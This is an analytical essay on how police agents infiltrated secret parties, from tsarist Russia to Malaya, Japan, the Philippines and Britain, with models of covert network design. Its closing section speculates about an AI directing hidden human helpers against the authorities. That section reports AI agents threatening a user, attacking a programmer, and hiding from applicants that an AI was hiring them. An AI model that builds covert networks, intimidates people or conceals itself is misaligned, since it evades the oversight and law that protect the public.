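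The 10% is the weakest part of the calculation. It describes one party's émigrés in one city, where the police had a special office to watch them, and includes only the police agents whom historians have identified. Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (2025), in *In the Shadow of Silence*, warn that gaps in data on secret networks are not random. Investigators look hardest at people they already know about, so the records show some members in detail and miss others. A range of 5% to 15% is safer than a single figure, and gives a committee of seven a 30% to 68% chance of containing a police agent.

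The formula also assumes that one member's treachery doesn't make another's more or less likely. The police agents in Kukushkin's circle in Moscow show that this is not quite true of people, and it would be much less true of copies of one AI model, which share their flaws. If police agents cluster in a few groups, more committees will have no agents, but those that have any will tend to have several. The tsarist police tried to avoid this by placing several agents in every organisation, which made a committee with no agents less likely.

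### How promotion raises the chance

Parties do not choose their leaders at random, and the police could influence the choice by arresting an agent's rivals. Suppose ten people are candidates for a seat and one is a police agent. If the party cannot tell the agent from the others, he has a 10% chance of getting the seat. If the police first arrest six of the nine honest candidates, he is one of four, and his chance rises to 25%.

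In general, if a share s of the honest candidates is still free and the police leave their own agents alone, a newly filled seat goes to a police agent with probability:

p ÷ (p + s(1 − p))

| Honest candidates still free | Chance that a seat goes to a police agent | Chance of at least one on a committee of seven |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 52% |
| Half | 18% | 75% |
| A third | 25% | 87% |
| A fifth | 36% | 95% |

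Further arrests increase the police agent's chance of getting the next seat, while new recruits reduce it. If the police again arrest two of every three honest candidates and nobody new comes forward, the agent's chance reaches 50%.

The police could not use this method without limit, because they had to leave some honest people at liberty so that suspicion would not fall on their agent. But by the summer of 1913 the party had hardly anyone in Russia to whom it could give its secret work except Malinovsky and his fellow deputies.

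Finding one known police agent among the seven people elected at Prague neither confirms nor refutes this. A committee of seven would contain at most one agent about 45% of the time if each seat had a 25% chance of going to an agent, and 85% of the time if the chance was 10%. The better evidence for the effect of promotion is that the police directive recommended the method and that Azef and Malinovsky both benefited from it.

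### What one police agent can see

The harm also depends on the police agent's position in the organisation. An organisation of 55 people might have ten cells of five under a centre of five. Each member of the centre directs two cells and knows everyone in them. An ordinary member knows only the other four people in his cell, and a cell's leader also knows one person in the centre.

| Where the police agent sits | Other members he can name, out of 54 | Share |
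|---|---|---|
| Ordinary member of a cell | 4 | 7% |
| Leader of a cell | 5 | 9% |
| Member of the centre | 14 | 26% |
| Member of the centre who deals with every cell | 54 | 100% |

Malinovsky's position was closest to the one in the last row of the table. He dealt with the Central Committee, the Duma deputies, *Pravda*, the unions and Lenin's circle abroad. Ten police agents, one among the ordinary members of each cell, would expose less than a person in that position, because together they could name the other 40 people in the cells but nobody in the centre.

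The cells still protect people. If 10% of the members are police agents, an honest member of a cell of five has a 34% chance of sharing it with at least one of them. In a cell of ten the chance is 61%, and in a cell of two it is 10%. But dividing 50 people into pairs instead of fives would give the centre 25 cells to direct instead of ten, and the extra meetings and letters would give street watchers and postal clerks more to find.

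The centre could also know less. If its members knew only the leaders of their two cells, a police agent there could name six people instead of 14. But the centre could not then replace an arrested leader from within his cell, or check a leader's account with anyone else. Lenin wanted the names partly for these reasons.

The table counts only the people a police agent can name himself, but the police can arrest and question those people, who may name others. *Heavy context dependence* (2015) describes a simulation of randomly linked soldiers in an underground army. A few disclosed themselves spontaneously, and others followed when someone they were linked to had done so. When followers were common, three spontaneous disclosures were enough to expose almost the whole network. Real members do not form links at random, but the simulation helps explain why the Bolsheviks put so much emphasis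 on silence under questioning, since a prisoner who said nothing did not expose anyone else.

### Why the centre knows so much

Georg Simmel, a German sociologist whose essay on secret societies appeared in English in 1906, thought that a secret group needs firm central direction to survive. He assumed that such a group is under constant threat of betrayal and that its members can rely only on one another's silence, which a moment's carelessness can break. One of his examples was the Waldensians, a medieval religious movement that persecution drove into secrecy. They could no longer hold regular assemblies, and they split into branches that quarrelled and declined.

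Simmel also saw that a group could protect its centre by revealing its secrets to newcomers gradually. He described the Omladina, a Czech secret society with two ranks of leaders, "thumbs" and "fingers". Each thumb led four fingers, who knew one another, and each finger instructed the ordinary members assigned to him. Only the first thumb knew all the other thumbs. A finger who informed could expose little beyond his own group of leaders and the members he instructed, but the first thumb could have given away every other thumb.

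*From Resistance to Terror*, an article on the Jonestown commune, summarises Simmel's view that secret societies have the ordinary features of groups, including separateness and centralisation, to a greater degree. It lists Bonnie Erickson among the scholars who found weaknesses in his approach. In "Secret Societies and Social Structure" (1981), Erickson compared several secret groups and found that they did not share a single structure. She argued that people who face serious risk recruit those they already trust, so the group takes the shape of the friendships, families and workplaces that existed before it.

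Both arguments fit the Bolsheviks. Lenin designed a centralised party, as Simmel would have expected, but it grew through personal recommendations. Erickson's argument also suggests that the table of 55 people understates how many people an informer in a cell can identify. If an ordinary member had once worked or been exiled with three people in other cells, he could name seven people instead of four, even if the organisers had forbidden him to meet his old friends.

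The political scientist Jacob Shapiro gives another reason for a strong centre in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). He assumes that leaders and subordinates want different things and leaders cannot easily see what subordinates do. Subordinates may waste or steal money, or use more violence than the leaders think useful. To control them, leaders need reports, accounts and regular contact, all of which help the police. Shapiro concludes that leaders accept less security when they need more control.

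Most Bolshevik work involved no killing, so uncontrolled violence mattered less to Lenin than to the leaders Shapiro has in mind. But Lenin had the same problem of control with politics and money. *Pravda*'s editors cut his attacks on the Mensheviks, and he could do little about it alone from Kraków. He needed someone in St Petersburg who could report on the editors and deputies and press his views on them, and Malinovsky was well placed to do both.

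### Models of secrecy against communication

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, score possible networks on secrecy and ease of communication to find the best balance between them. As *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) explains, the communication score is 1 if everyone is directly linked, and falls as messages have to pass through more people. The secrecy score is the share of the network that the authorities can expect to miss after discovering one member. The best network is the one with the highest product of the two scores.

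They first assume that the authorities are equally likely to discover any member, and that each of his links then comes to light with the same probability. The two best designs are a network in which everyone is linked to everyone else, and a star in which everyone is linked only to one central person. For a committee of seven, the combined scores are:

| Chance that a link comes to light | Everyone linked | Star |
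|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Members may as well talk freely if the police have less than a 50% chance of tracing a contact, but they should communicate through one person if the chance is higher. At 50% the two designs are equally good, whatever the size of the network. *Terrorist Network* (Nasution and Elfida, 2011) reports the same threshold.

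The star scores lower if well-connected members are easier to discover, which is Lindelauf and colleagues' other main assumption. In this case they also assume that discovering a member reveals all his contacts. The star's score for seven people then falls to 0.26, because finding the central person exposes everyone. A simple ring, in which each person knows two others, scores 0.29. The best designs under these assumptions are rings or wheels with some extra links.

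Neither assumption describes police who can choose where to place their agent, since they would aim for the best-connected post. In a star of seven, an agent at the centre exposes everyone, so the secrecy score is zero. In a ring of seven, an agent anywhere exposes himself and two others, leaving four hidden. So although the star is the best design against police who are good at tracing contacts, it is one of the worst against police who can place an agent at its centre.

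The Algerian independence movement's command in Algiers was organised something like a star network in the 1950s. *Network Detection Theory and Performance* (Smith, Senne and colleagues, 2013) describes separate branches that communicated only with the chief, Yassef Saadi, who stayed for several months within 200 yards of the French army commandant's office. The design protected the branches from one another's mistakes, but it depended on Saadi's loyalty.

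Leaders can also design a network around their own safety. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) models a leader who arranges everyone's links and chooses where in the network to hide. The best designs leave some members isolated and connect the rest in a ring, or in a core with other members around it. The right choice depends on how much the leader values security over efficiency.

Real groups often differ from the networks these models show to be best. Januar and colleagues note that secret networks are not generally sparser than ordinary ones. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* reports that the groups behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid became more tightly linked as the attacks approached, and hardly reorganised to protect their communications. One explanation is that groups that feel safe spend their effort on the attack instead.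 The same review cites a calculation that if everyone in a group knows everyone else, and the authorities detect each link with probability r, they will very probably find a group of 1/(2r²) people or more. That threshold is 50 people when r is 10%, but only 12 or 13 when r is 20%, so a modest improvement in surveillance can make a tightly linked group unsafe.

### Hierarchy or cells

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, ask when a group should choose a hierarchy and when cells. In their model, members may give one another damaging information about themselves, such as their identity or whereabouts. If Ann gives Bob this information, he can punish her for letting the group down, which makes her more likely to cooperate. But if the authorities catch Bob, they catch Ann too.

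Their simplest example has four members, A, B, C and D. The group gains 1 for each member linked to someone who can punish him and loses 2 for each member caught. The authorities catch A and B with probability 1/4 each, and C and D with a higher probability, β. A's link to B does extra harm only if the authorities catch B and would not otherwise have caught A. The expected loss from the link is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/8, which is less than the gain of 1, so A and B should exchange information.

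C can then give his information either to D or to one of the first pair. If he gives it to D, he is in danger whenever the authorities catch D, which happens with probability β. If he gives it to A or B, he is in danger whenever the authorities catch either of them, which happens with probability 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. When β is below 7/16, C and D should form a pair. When it is above 7/16, they should both give their information to A or B, and the group becomes a hierarchy with its two safest members at the centre.

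In general, if the authorities are about equally likely to catch anyone, the group should either exchange no information or split into pairs. If some members are much safer than others, the safest one or two should hold information on those most at risk. Where equal scrutiny would lead the group to form pairs, the authorities do better to leave one member alone and investigate all the others equally, because the group then forms a less efficient hierarchy around him.

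In the model, a member whom the authorities leave alone is loyal, but the tsarist police could also leave alone someone who worked for them. A party that gives its secrets to whoever seems hardest to arrest will tend to pick a police agent, since the police are protecting him. The model's advice is good against outside investigators, but following it would have led the Bolsheviks to give their secrets to Malinovsky.

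Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider authorities who find members through their criminal activity instead of investigating them individually. Even if all the members start out equally safe, the best structure can then be a hierarchy in which a central person holds the information but takes no part in the crimes. They think this matches the Mafia. It also fits the Bolshevik leaders abroad, but not Malinovsky, who was as active as anyone.

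### Tests of loyalty

An organisation that must trust a few people with a great deal has to choose them well. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta studied how criminals do this. He assumes that an impostor will imitate any sign of loyalty unless the sacrifice is too great. A test is therefore useful only if it requires a sacrifice that an honest candidate would make and an impostor would not. Committing a serious crime can be such a test, because most police forces forbid their officers to do it.

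The Socialist Revolutionaries used a test of this kind when they ordered suspects to carry out an attack. The test worked only as long as the police kept to their own rules. Zhuchenko's case officer got round it by making her group's bomb harmless, and Azef passed it by organising real assassinations.

The Bolsheviks mostly asked members to print, smuggle, organise and spend time in prison, all of which a case officer could allow or arrange. The party could have demanded violence, but that would have driven away many of the workers it wanted and put lives at risk.

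The formula shows how much a good test reduces exposure. Suppose 90% of honest candidates pass and only 30% of police agents do. The share of police agents among those who pass falls from 10% to 3.6%, and the chance of at least one on a committee of seven falls from 52% to 22%. If police agents pass as often as honest candidates, the chance stays at 52%, however hard the test is.

Even a good test goes out of date, because the police can turn a member years after he passes it. The party therefore had more reason to test people after an arrest than when they joined. Gambetta also describes how criminals bind themselves to one another by sharing compromising secrets, much as Ann does with Bob. This is dangerous if the police also learn the secrets, as they did with Malinovsky's criminal past.

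### Which parts of discipline protect

Some parts of party discipline protected the Bolsheviks, above all silence under questioning and telling people only what they needed to know. Lenin would have called discipline the party's main defence and objected to treating it as a weakness.

Other parts made a well-placed police agent more dangerous. The party relied on a small body of full-time revolutionaries, so the police could arrest most of its possible leaders. Members who obeyed orders to attend a meeting without asking who else knew about it were easy to trap. Police agents also lasted longer when loyalty to the leader meant rejecting accusations against his favourites. An agent with a one in two chance of exposure each year lasts two years on average, while one with a one in five chance lasts five.

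The same policy can both protect and harm a party. Suppose strict silence halves the share of police agents in a party, from 10% to 5%, but the party chooses its leaders from so few people that the police can arrest two-thirds of the honest candidates. The chance of at least one police agent on a committee of seven is then 64%, compared with 52% without either change. If the pool of candidates were too large for the police to thin out, silence would lower the chance to 30%.

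The party could have kept the silence and the need-to-know rule without giving one man so many jobs. In the earlier example of an organisation with ten cells, suppose each post in the centre has a 25% chance of going to a police agent. If one person deals with all ten cells, the police have a 25% chance of seeing every cell. If five people deal with two cells each, the police still see two and a half cells on average. They are much more likely to see at least some cells, because the chance that at least one of the five is an agent is 76%, but the chance that they see all ten falls to about one in a thousand.

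Dividing the work this way makes sense for an organisation that can survive losing a few cells but not all of them. But it takes five capable people instead of one, and by 1913 the arrests had left the Bolsheviks in Russia with very few such people. Cells that work too independently can also drift away from their leaders. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* gives the example of al-Qaeda, which loosened its command under pressure after 2001. One of its offshoots, the Islamic State, later became one of its strongest rivals.

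## Whether other parties show the same weakness

The five conditions come from two Russian parties that fought the same police, so they may describe the Okhrana better than they describe secret parties in general. The Communist parties founded after 1917 offer a test because many of them copied the Bolsheviks' organisation, but they faced very different police forces. The Communist International (Comintern) also warned them about police agents.

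### Lai Teck in Malaya

Lai Teck rose even higher than Malinovsky. From April 1939 until early 1947 he was secretary-general of the Malayan Communist Party, an illegal and mostly Chinese party in British-ruled Malaya and Singapore. He had been a British police agent since 1934, and during the Japanese occupation of 1942–1945 he also worked for the Kempeitai, the Japanese military police.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Vietnamese Secret Agent Who Spied for Three Different Countries*, the French authorities in Indochina arrested Lai Teck in 1925 and released him once he agreed to inform on his comrades. They later passed him to the British, who wanted someone inside the Malayan Communist Party. *An Investigation into the Leadership, Ideology, and Organization of the Malayan Communist Movement* (Yong, 1997) shows that he joined the party's Central Committee in May 1935, within about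 a year of arriving.

Lai Teck rose quickly in the Malayan Communist Party partly because he said the Comintern had sent him. The party was only four years old when he arrived, and in 1937 the average age of its leaders was about 26. He was in his thirties, knew Communist theory well and took minutes in French. Members called him "Malaya's Lenin".

A Malayan Communist Party inquiry concluded in 1948 that Lai Teck had never worked for the Comintern. Hara (2016), in *The Malayan Communist Party as Recorded in the Comintern Files*, also concludes that Moscow did not send him, because the files contain nothing about him. Their silence is weak evidence on its own, since another historian had cited Moscow documents on Lai Teck that were missing from Hara's copies. The party would have struggled to check at the time whether the Comintern had sent him, because in 1931 the police had arrested both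 the head of its Shanghai office and the envoy he had sent to Singapore.

Arrests then made it easier for Lai Teck to rise, as they had for Malinovsky. Yong can identify ten members of the Central Committee in September 1936, when Lai Teck became deputy secretary. The police arrested the party secretary four months later. During 1937, helped by Lai Teck's information, they arrested 13 Central Committee members and some 20 labour leaders and deported them to China. Only three of the ten were still on the committee in April 1939. If the party had drawn its leader by lot from those of the ten who remained, Lai Teck's chance would have risen from one in ten to one in three.

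The British deported the people Lai Teck betrayed, but the Japanese killed them. The Kempeitai caught him soon after Singapore fell in February 1942, and he bargained for his life. According to Wain's *Lai Teck* (2011), he drew them a chart of the party's organisation. On 1 September 1942 more than 2,000 Japanese troops surrounded a secret conference at Batu Caves, near Kuala Lumpur, and killed 18 people. Lai Teck had told the Japanese about the conference, and he explained his absence by saying his car had broken down. According to Yong, 12 of the 17 people who sat on the Central Committee between 1939 and 1941 had died at Japanese hands by the end of 1944.

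One captured member learned what Lai Teck was doing and got word to the party. Lai Teck had the Japanese release the man, used the release as proof that the man was the traitor, and had him buried alive. In October 1945 another victim, Wee Mon Cheng, set out a documented case against Lai Teck, but the party re-elected Lai Teck a few months later.

His fall began when members found that party funds were paying for several wives and mistresses and for secret businesses. Serious accusations about his dealings with the Japanese followed, and visiting Vietnamese Communists began asking about his past. The Central Committee summoned him in early 1947 to answer the accusations about the Japanese, but he fled with most of the party's funds. Communists in Bangkok strangled him later that year. The party's inquiry took another year, and its report still did not plainly identify him as a British agent.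 The party had found out about his dealings with the Japanese, but apparently not about his work for the British, who were back in charge.

All five conditions were present in Malaya, yet the party grew. Hara quotes Yong's figures, taken from police files, of 379 members in March 1937 and 5,000 in 1941. Yong attributes the growth to anger at Japan's invasion of China and to the party's strength in the trade unions, which let it replace people it lost. He also suspects that Lai Teck steered the party towards a moderate line that avoided conflict with the British. But Lai Teck, like Malinovsky, could harm his comrades far more than he could influence the party's politics. The Comintern wanted a similar line, and in January 1940 the party, under Lai Teck, adopted a programme that demanded the expulsion of the British from Malaya.

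### "M" in Japan and Childs in the United States

The Japanese Communist Party, founded illegally in 1922, rebuilt its leadership in 1931 after mass arrests. One of the new leaders used the name Matsumura, and historians call him "M". He had studied in Moscow, which was a strong recommendation, and most accounts say the political police recruited him after an arrest. The party put him in charge of its money and housing, so he knew where the other leaders lived and met.

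On 6 October 1932 three members robbed a Tokyo bank of 31,700 yen for the party. Only one member of the Central Committee had known of the plan, and the party later blamed M for it. The robbery let the government present the Communists as gangsters. At the end of the month the police arrested delegates gathering for a conference at the resort of Atami, and rounded up most of the leadership. M disappeared and never stood trial, which suggested that he was the informer. His real name, Iizuka Mitsunobu, became widely known only after his death in 1965.

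The surviving leaders became much more suspicious. In December 1933 they seized and interrogated two members of their Central Committee as suspected police agents. One, Obata Tatsuo, died during the interrogation, and people still dispute whether he was an agent. The other, Ōizumi Kenzō, later admitted in court that he had worked for the police.

Morris Childs, like Zinaida Zhuchenko in Russia, became a police agent without having been arrested. He had studied in Moscow and edited the American Communist Party's newspaper, the *Daily Worker*, but by the early 1950s he was ill and out of office. The FBI recruited his brother Jack and then, in 1952, Morris. He returned to party work and became its main link with Moscow. From 1958 to 1977 he made more than 50 trips to the Soviet Union and other Communist countries, while the brothers handled millions of dollars in Soviet subsidies. The Soviet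 leader Leonid Brezhnev decorated him, and the United States later did too. Neither the party nor the Soviet secret police caught him in those years. The historian David Garrow made the operation public in 1981.

### The purges in the Philippines

The Communist Party of the Philippines believed accusations too easily, the opposite of the mistake that had protected Azef. According to de Jong's *Hunting Specters*, by the early 1980s the party claimed about 15,000 fighters in its New People's Army and a similar number of political organisers. President Ferdinand Marcos's army did send infiltrators, known as "deep penetration agents", so the party had reason to look for them.

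The worst purge took place on the southern island of Mindanao from about mid-1985 to mid-1986. It was called *Kampanyang Ahos*, or "garlic campaign", because garlic is supposed to keep evil spirits away. The party's regional commission was away when its caretakers received reports of infiltrators. According to *Hunting Specters*, the caretakers so feared the damage that they ordered a hunt without waiting for the commission to return. Members tortured their comrades into confessing and naming others, and killed many of them.

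Smaller purges took place in other regions. Justice in Translation (2023), which published an internal party memorandum on handling military spies, puts the death toll of one of these purges, Operation Twilight, at around 30.

Nobody has a full count of the dead. Both de Jong and *"Anti-infiltration" purge campaign*, a special report by the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer, put the number in the hundreds. Published estimates for Mindanao usually fall between 600 and 900, so the total for all the purges was probably around 700 to 1,100. In The Philippine Star's *Gonzales says Joma-CPP undertaking another bloody purge* (2006), a government security official put it at 7,000 or more. That would be almost a quarter of all the fighters and organisers the party claimed, and the official, as an opponent of the party, had a reason to exaggerate.

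Torture made the hunt useless as well as cruel. Suppose 2% of the suspects are infiltrators, and that torture makes 90% of infiltrators and 80% of innocent people confess. A confession then raises the probability of guilt from 2% to only about 2.2%, so about 98 of every 100 people who confess are innocent. The hunt also produces new suspects. If five suspects each name two new people, and each of those names two more, the party has 315 suspects after five rounds. To the investigators, the growing list looks like proof of a large conspiracy.

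The purges did more damage than most infiltrators could have. ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflict, describes the party as close to collapse afterwards, and the party split in the 1990s. In an interview with Bulatlat (2002), a spokesman for the party's side blamed the killings on "criminal renegades" and said the party had condemned them from 1992 onwards. But the Inquirer found the party had disciplined only seven organisers. The caretakers could have barred suspects from secret work until the commission returned, as the Socialist Revolutionaries did with Tsipin. They would have lost some labour, but they could have lifted the ban later.

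### Gu Shunzhang and the Chinese party's own agents

The Chinese Communists had agents inside the police, a defence that the Bolsheviks lacked. In 1927 the Nationalists, who soon governed most of China, turned on the Communists and drove them underground. The party's Central Committee hid in Shanghai, and Zhou Enlai, later China's prime minister, organised an intelligence service to protect it. One of his agents, Qian Zhuangfei, became confidential secretary to the head of the Nationalists' secret police in Nanjing.

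Gu Shunzhang ran much of the Chinese Communists' secret work, including the squad that killed informers, and he knew the leaders' addresses. The Nationalists caught him in Wuhan in late April 1931 and got him to change sides. He gave away the party's organisation in the city, and the police executed more than ten leading Communists there. But he would reveal what he knew about Shanghai only to the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, in person.

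The Wuhan police telegraphed the news to Nanjing, where Qian read it first. He held the message back and sent a warning to Shanghai. Gu's journey to Nanjing took two days, and in that time Zhou and most of the other leaders moved house and changed their contacts.

The warning saved the leadership, but Gu's betrayal still harmed the party. Qian and his fellow agents had to flee, so the party lost its best sources. Gu's information also led the police to Xiang Zhongfa, the party's general secretary, whom they arrested that June and executed. The Communists killed members of Gu's family in reprisal. The leaders' escape also took a good deal of luck. If Gu had talked about Shanghai at once, or if another clerk had opened the telegram, Zhou would probably have been caught.

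An agent in the police could also have given the Bolsheviks evidence from the police's side, which they lacked in 1914. Burtsev had shown how valuable such sources were, but he had to wait for policemen to come to him.

From 1935 until its victory in 1949, the Chinese party seems to have kept its top leadership free of police agents. One senior leader, Zhang Guotao, went over to the Nationalists in 1938, but he did so openly. The leaders probably avoided infiltration mainly because they by then lived in territory that their own army held, where the Nationalist police could not arrest them and offer a bargain. The Communists who stayed behind in Shanghai lacked this protection, and in 1934 the police arrested and turned two successive heads of the party's bureau there. The two groups belonged to the same party and had much the same training, so the comparison suggests that the police's power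 to arrest people mattered more than the rules of secrecy.

The Chinese Communist Party was no less suspicious when its members were safe from arrest. In 1943 its security chief, Kang Sheng, ran a campaign in the Communist capital, Yan'an, that forced thousands of people to confess to spying. The party later cleared most of them.

The claim about the leadership also depends on limited evidence. *Edging in from Cold*, an article on the history of Chinese intelligence, reports that Chinese officials, like their Western counterparts, treated secrecy as an absolute value and opposed any disclosure of past operations. A party that still governs has little reason to reveal that it once promoted a police agent.

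### Small parties and open campaigns in Britain

British left-wing groups worked in the open, so their experience helps show whether a looser movement is safer. In July 1968 London's Metropolitan Police set up a unit, later called the Special Demonstration Squad, to gather information about protests against the Vietnam War. Its officers took false names, joined political groups and often stayed for years. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) covers the unit's work up to 1982.

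The officers reported on both small Trotskyist parties and campaigns that anyone could join. The parties followed Trotsky's version of Communism and kept some of Lenin's ideas about discipline. Declassified UK describes the Socialist Workers Party, the best-known of them, as the clearest example of infiltration. At least one officer became treasurer of one of its branches. Campaigns were no harder to enter, and an officer who called himself Rick Gibson reached the national leadership of the Troops Out Movement, which wanted the British army to leave Northern Ireland.

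In the mid-1970s Gibson tried to join Big Flame, a small socialist group whose members distrusted him. They looked up his birth certificate and then found a death certificate for the same person, because the police had given him the identity of a dead child. This check would not have exposed Malinovsky, who was using his own name by the time he joined the party and had a real career in the unions.

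The inquiry concluded that the infiltration was not justified and, as The Independent reported, that the unit should have closed. In the Morning Star, Lindsey German, a former leader of the Socialist Workers Party, pointed to the inquiry's finding that officers had collected a "remarkable" amount of information on people who did not threaten public order.

As in Russia's legal unions, police still infiltrated organisations that worked openly, but they had fewer secrets to betray. The officers still did harm by passing personal details to MI5, and some deceived women into sexual relationships.

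The harm was also limited because it was legal to belong to these groups, so the police had no reason to round up their leaders. The Malayan party had the same police agent at its head under the British and the Japanese but suffered far more under the Japanese, which also suggests that the harm depends heavily on what the police are willing to do.

The table gives a rough judgement of which conditions each case met.

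| Condition | Lai Teck | "M" | Childs | British officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police could reach likely members | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The police recruited by arrest and bargain | Yes, twice | Probably | No | No |
| The group judged loyalty by service or reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's post gave him the group's main secrets | Yes | Yes | Many of them | Few to learn |
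| Leaders distrusted accusations | Yes | Not known | Not known | Not in Gibson's case |

In every case the group took good work or an impressive past as a sign of loyalty. Lai Teck had partly invented his past, while M and Childs really had studied in Moscow, but their credentials protected all three.

### The police agents nobody has found

Historians can study only the police agents they know about, and most of these came to light because something went wrong for the police. The revolution of 1917 opened the files on Malinovsky. Japan's defeat gave the British captured documents and prisoners who described Lai Teck's work for the Kempeitai. His work for the British is harder to document. Wain reports that Leon Comber, a historian who had served in the Malayan Special Branch, searched official archives in four countries and found no Special Branch file on him.

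Uneven exposure of police agents distorts the historical record. Suppose that 100 parties each had one police agent in the leadership, and that 30 of them faced governments that later fell. If historians learn of 80% of the agents where the government fell and 20% where it survived, they will know of 24 cases from the first group and 14 from the second, and will miss the other 62. Almost two-thirds of the known cases will come from parties whose governments fell, although these were less than a third of the total.

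The bias also affects the lessons drawn from these cases, because the known agents may have been more careless than the rest. Azef aroused suspicion partly by surviving every round-up, and Lai Teck partly by spending the party's money. A police agent who lived modestly and retired early would have left much less to notice.

Counting the parties in this section would not give a rate of infiltration, because each was included for its instructive story, and histories of police agents leave out parties that had none. Counts of agents can also be too high if they include people who confessed under torture.

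Britain's Undercover Policing Inquiry has an advantage here because it works from the records of a whole police unit, which include officers whom no activist ever caught. Most of the officers left their groups without being exposed, and many of the people they reported on learned the truth only decades later. This suggests that a group's failure to find a police agent is poor evidence that it has none. The published evidence is incomplete, because the Inquiry gave the government a closed report containing material that it could not safely publish. The unit's files show where it placed its officers, but they do not establish what share of all political groups had a police agent. They also cover undercover officers better than group members whom MI5 or other police units recruited.

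## Whether people who work for an AI could be turned

An AI-directed network is a hypothetical group of people, AI agents or both that takes direction from an AI pursuing its own aims and hides this from the authorities. No known case fits this description, though several have some of its features.

Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, shows that an AI can direct people. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the start-up Andon Labs signed a lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna hired the staff and later recommended dismissing one who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Luna works openly towards a goal that Andon Labs set, and the company is the workers' legal employer. Luna also did not act alone, as the company admits in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) that "we had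 to remind her to act".

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal study of AI agents that hire people to commit crimes, collects other partial cases. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude to attack some thirty targets. Claude did most of the work, but for human criminals. An AI agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training mined cryptocurrency without being asked, but it had no human helpers. Any judgement about the people in an AI-directed network therefore rests on analogy with cases like these and with human organisations.

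### Helpers who know and helpers who do not

Some people who work for an AI might not know it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and online tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 adverts that were public on 20 February. Software had posted at least 99 of them through channels meant for programs. A person could have been behind any of these, but some accounts posted too fast for someone typing by hand. One published 20 adverts, typically 28 seconds apart. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 adverts, including all 99 from software, so workers could not tell whether a person or a program had hired them.

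The tasks included taking a geotagged photograph of a glacier, telephoning a public library, and finding a named person in San Francisco. Another advert was for delivering an item to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. This is probably the advert Krook quotes, in which an AI agent asks for a cold Pepsi for "my human David".

Few adverts led to a hire. They offered 12,049 places, and Mehta and Deshkumar give the share filled as 0.8% in one passage and about 2.4% in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of AI agents, says that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and over a longer period before generalising from it.

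Luna's staff know that an AI manages them, but Luna told some applicants only if they asked. It explained that saying so in the advert would "likely deter good applicants".

A helper's knowledge also affects what the police can threaten him with. Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime is an "innocent agent", and the guilt falls on whoever used him. Krook's oldest example is Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, but not his wife, of murder. Similarly, someone an AI hires to rent a van commits no crime if he has no idea the van is for a bank robbery. But if he suspects it and avoids asking, a court may treat his wilful ignorance as knowledge.

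If a helper doesn't know about the crime, the police can ask him about his work without having to turn him, and he has little reason to lie. He is unlikely to come forward on his own, though, because he sees nothing to report. The police can also explain to him what he has been doing and ask him to accept the next job, which would make him a police agent without his having been disloyal to anyone. A helper who knows about the crime can tell them more but has a reason to keep quiet, so the police would have to bargain with him, much as the Okhrana bargained with its prisoners.

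### The five conditions applied to an AI's helpers

The first of the five conditions behind the Okhrana's success was that the parties recruited from people the police could reach. An AI that hires strangers is more exposed in this respect than the Bolsheviks, who asked acquaintances to vouch for newcomers. Luna offered some applicants a job after one phone call of five to 15 minutes. A police officer could apply for such a job or register as a worker on RentAHuman. But the site reported 539,000 workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks of opening, so an AI could also look for helpers beyond the reach of the police investigating it. This would work for online tasks, but anyone doing physical work has to be on the spot, where the local police can arrest them.

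Arrest and bargaining, the second condition, would work on people whether they served an AI or a party. Money might be enough for many, since the median price on RentAHuman was $25 per worker, which any police force could outbid. Unpaid workers would also have a grievance, one of the weaknesses the Okhrana directed its officers to look for. One of the researchers tested an advert by following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

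Helpers who were attached to the AI would be harder to turn. In 2021 a mentally ill young man, Jaswant Singh Chail, told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It answered that this was "very wise" and told him he could do it. Police caught him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, so the case does not show that an AI can recruit a loyal helper. Attachment appeared on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested, some grieving as if for a friend, that the company restored it to paying customers within days. But protesting to a company is far easier than refusing a deal from a prosecutor.

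An AI could also try to frighten helpers into silence. Krook describes an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair. In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. But the programmer then wrote about the attack publicly, so intimidation can lead its target to speak out. If an AI threatened to reveal a helper's crime, the police could weaken the threat by promising not to prosecute.

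The third condition, judging loyalty by service, would probably be riskier for an AI that never met its helpers, because it would see only a photograph, a screenshot or a finished delivery. The police could let their agent do the job properly, as they let Malinovsky make good speeches. Anthropic, working with Andon Labs on an earlier shop, found that newer models made its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, much better at dealing with honest customers. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about imposters. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory. A more capable AI might compare every helper's record without tiring, which no Bolshevik committee could do.

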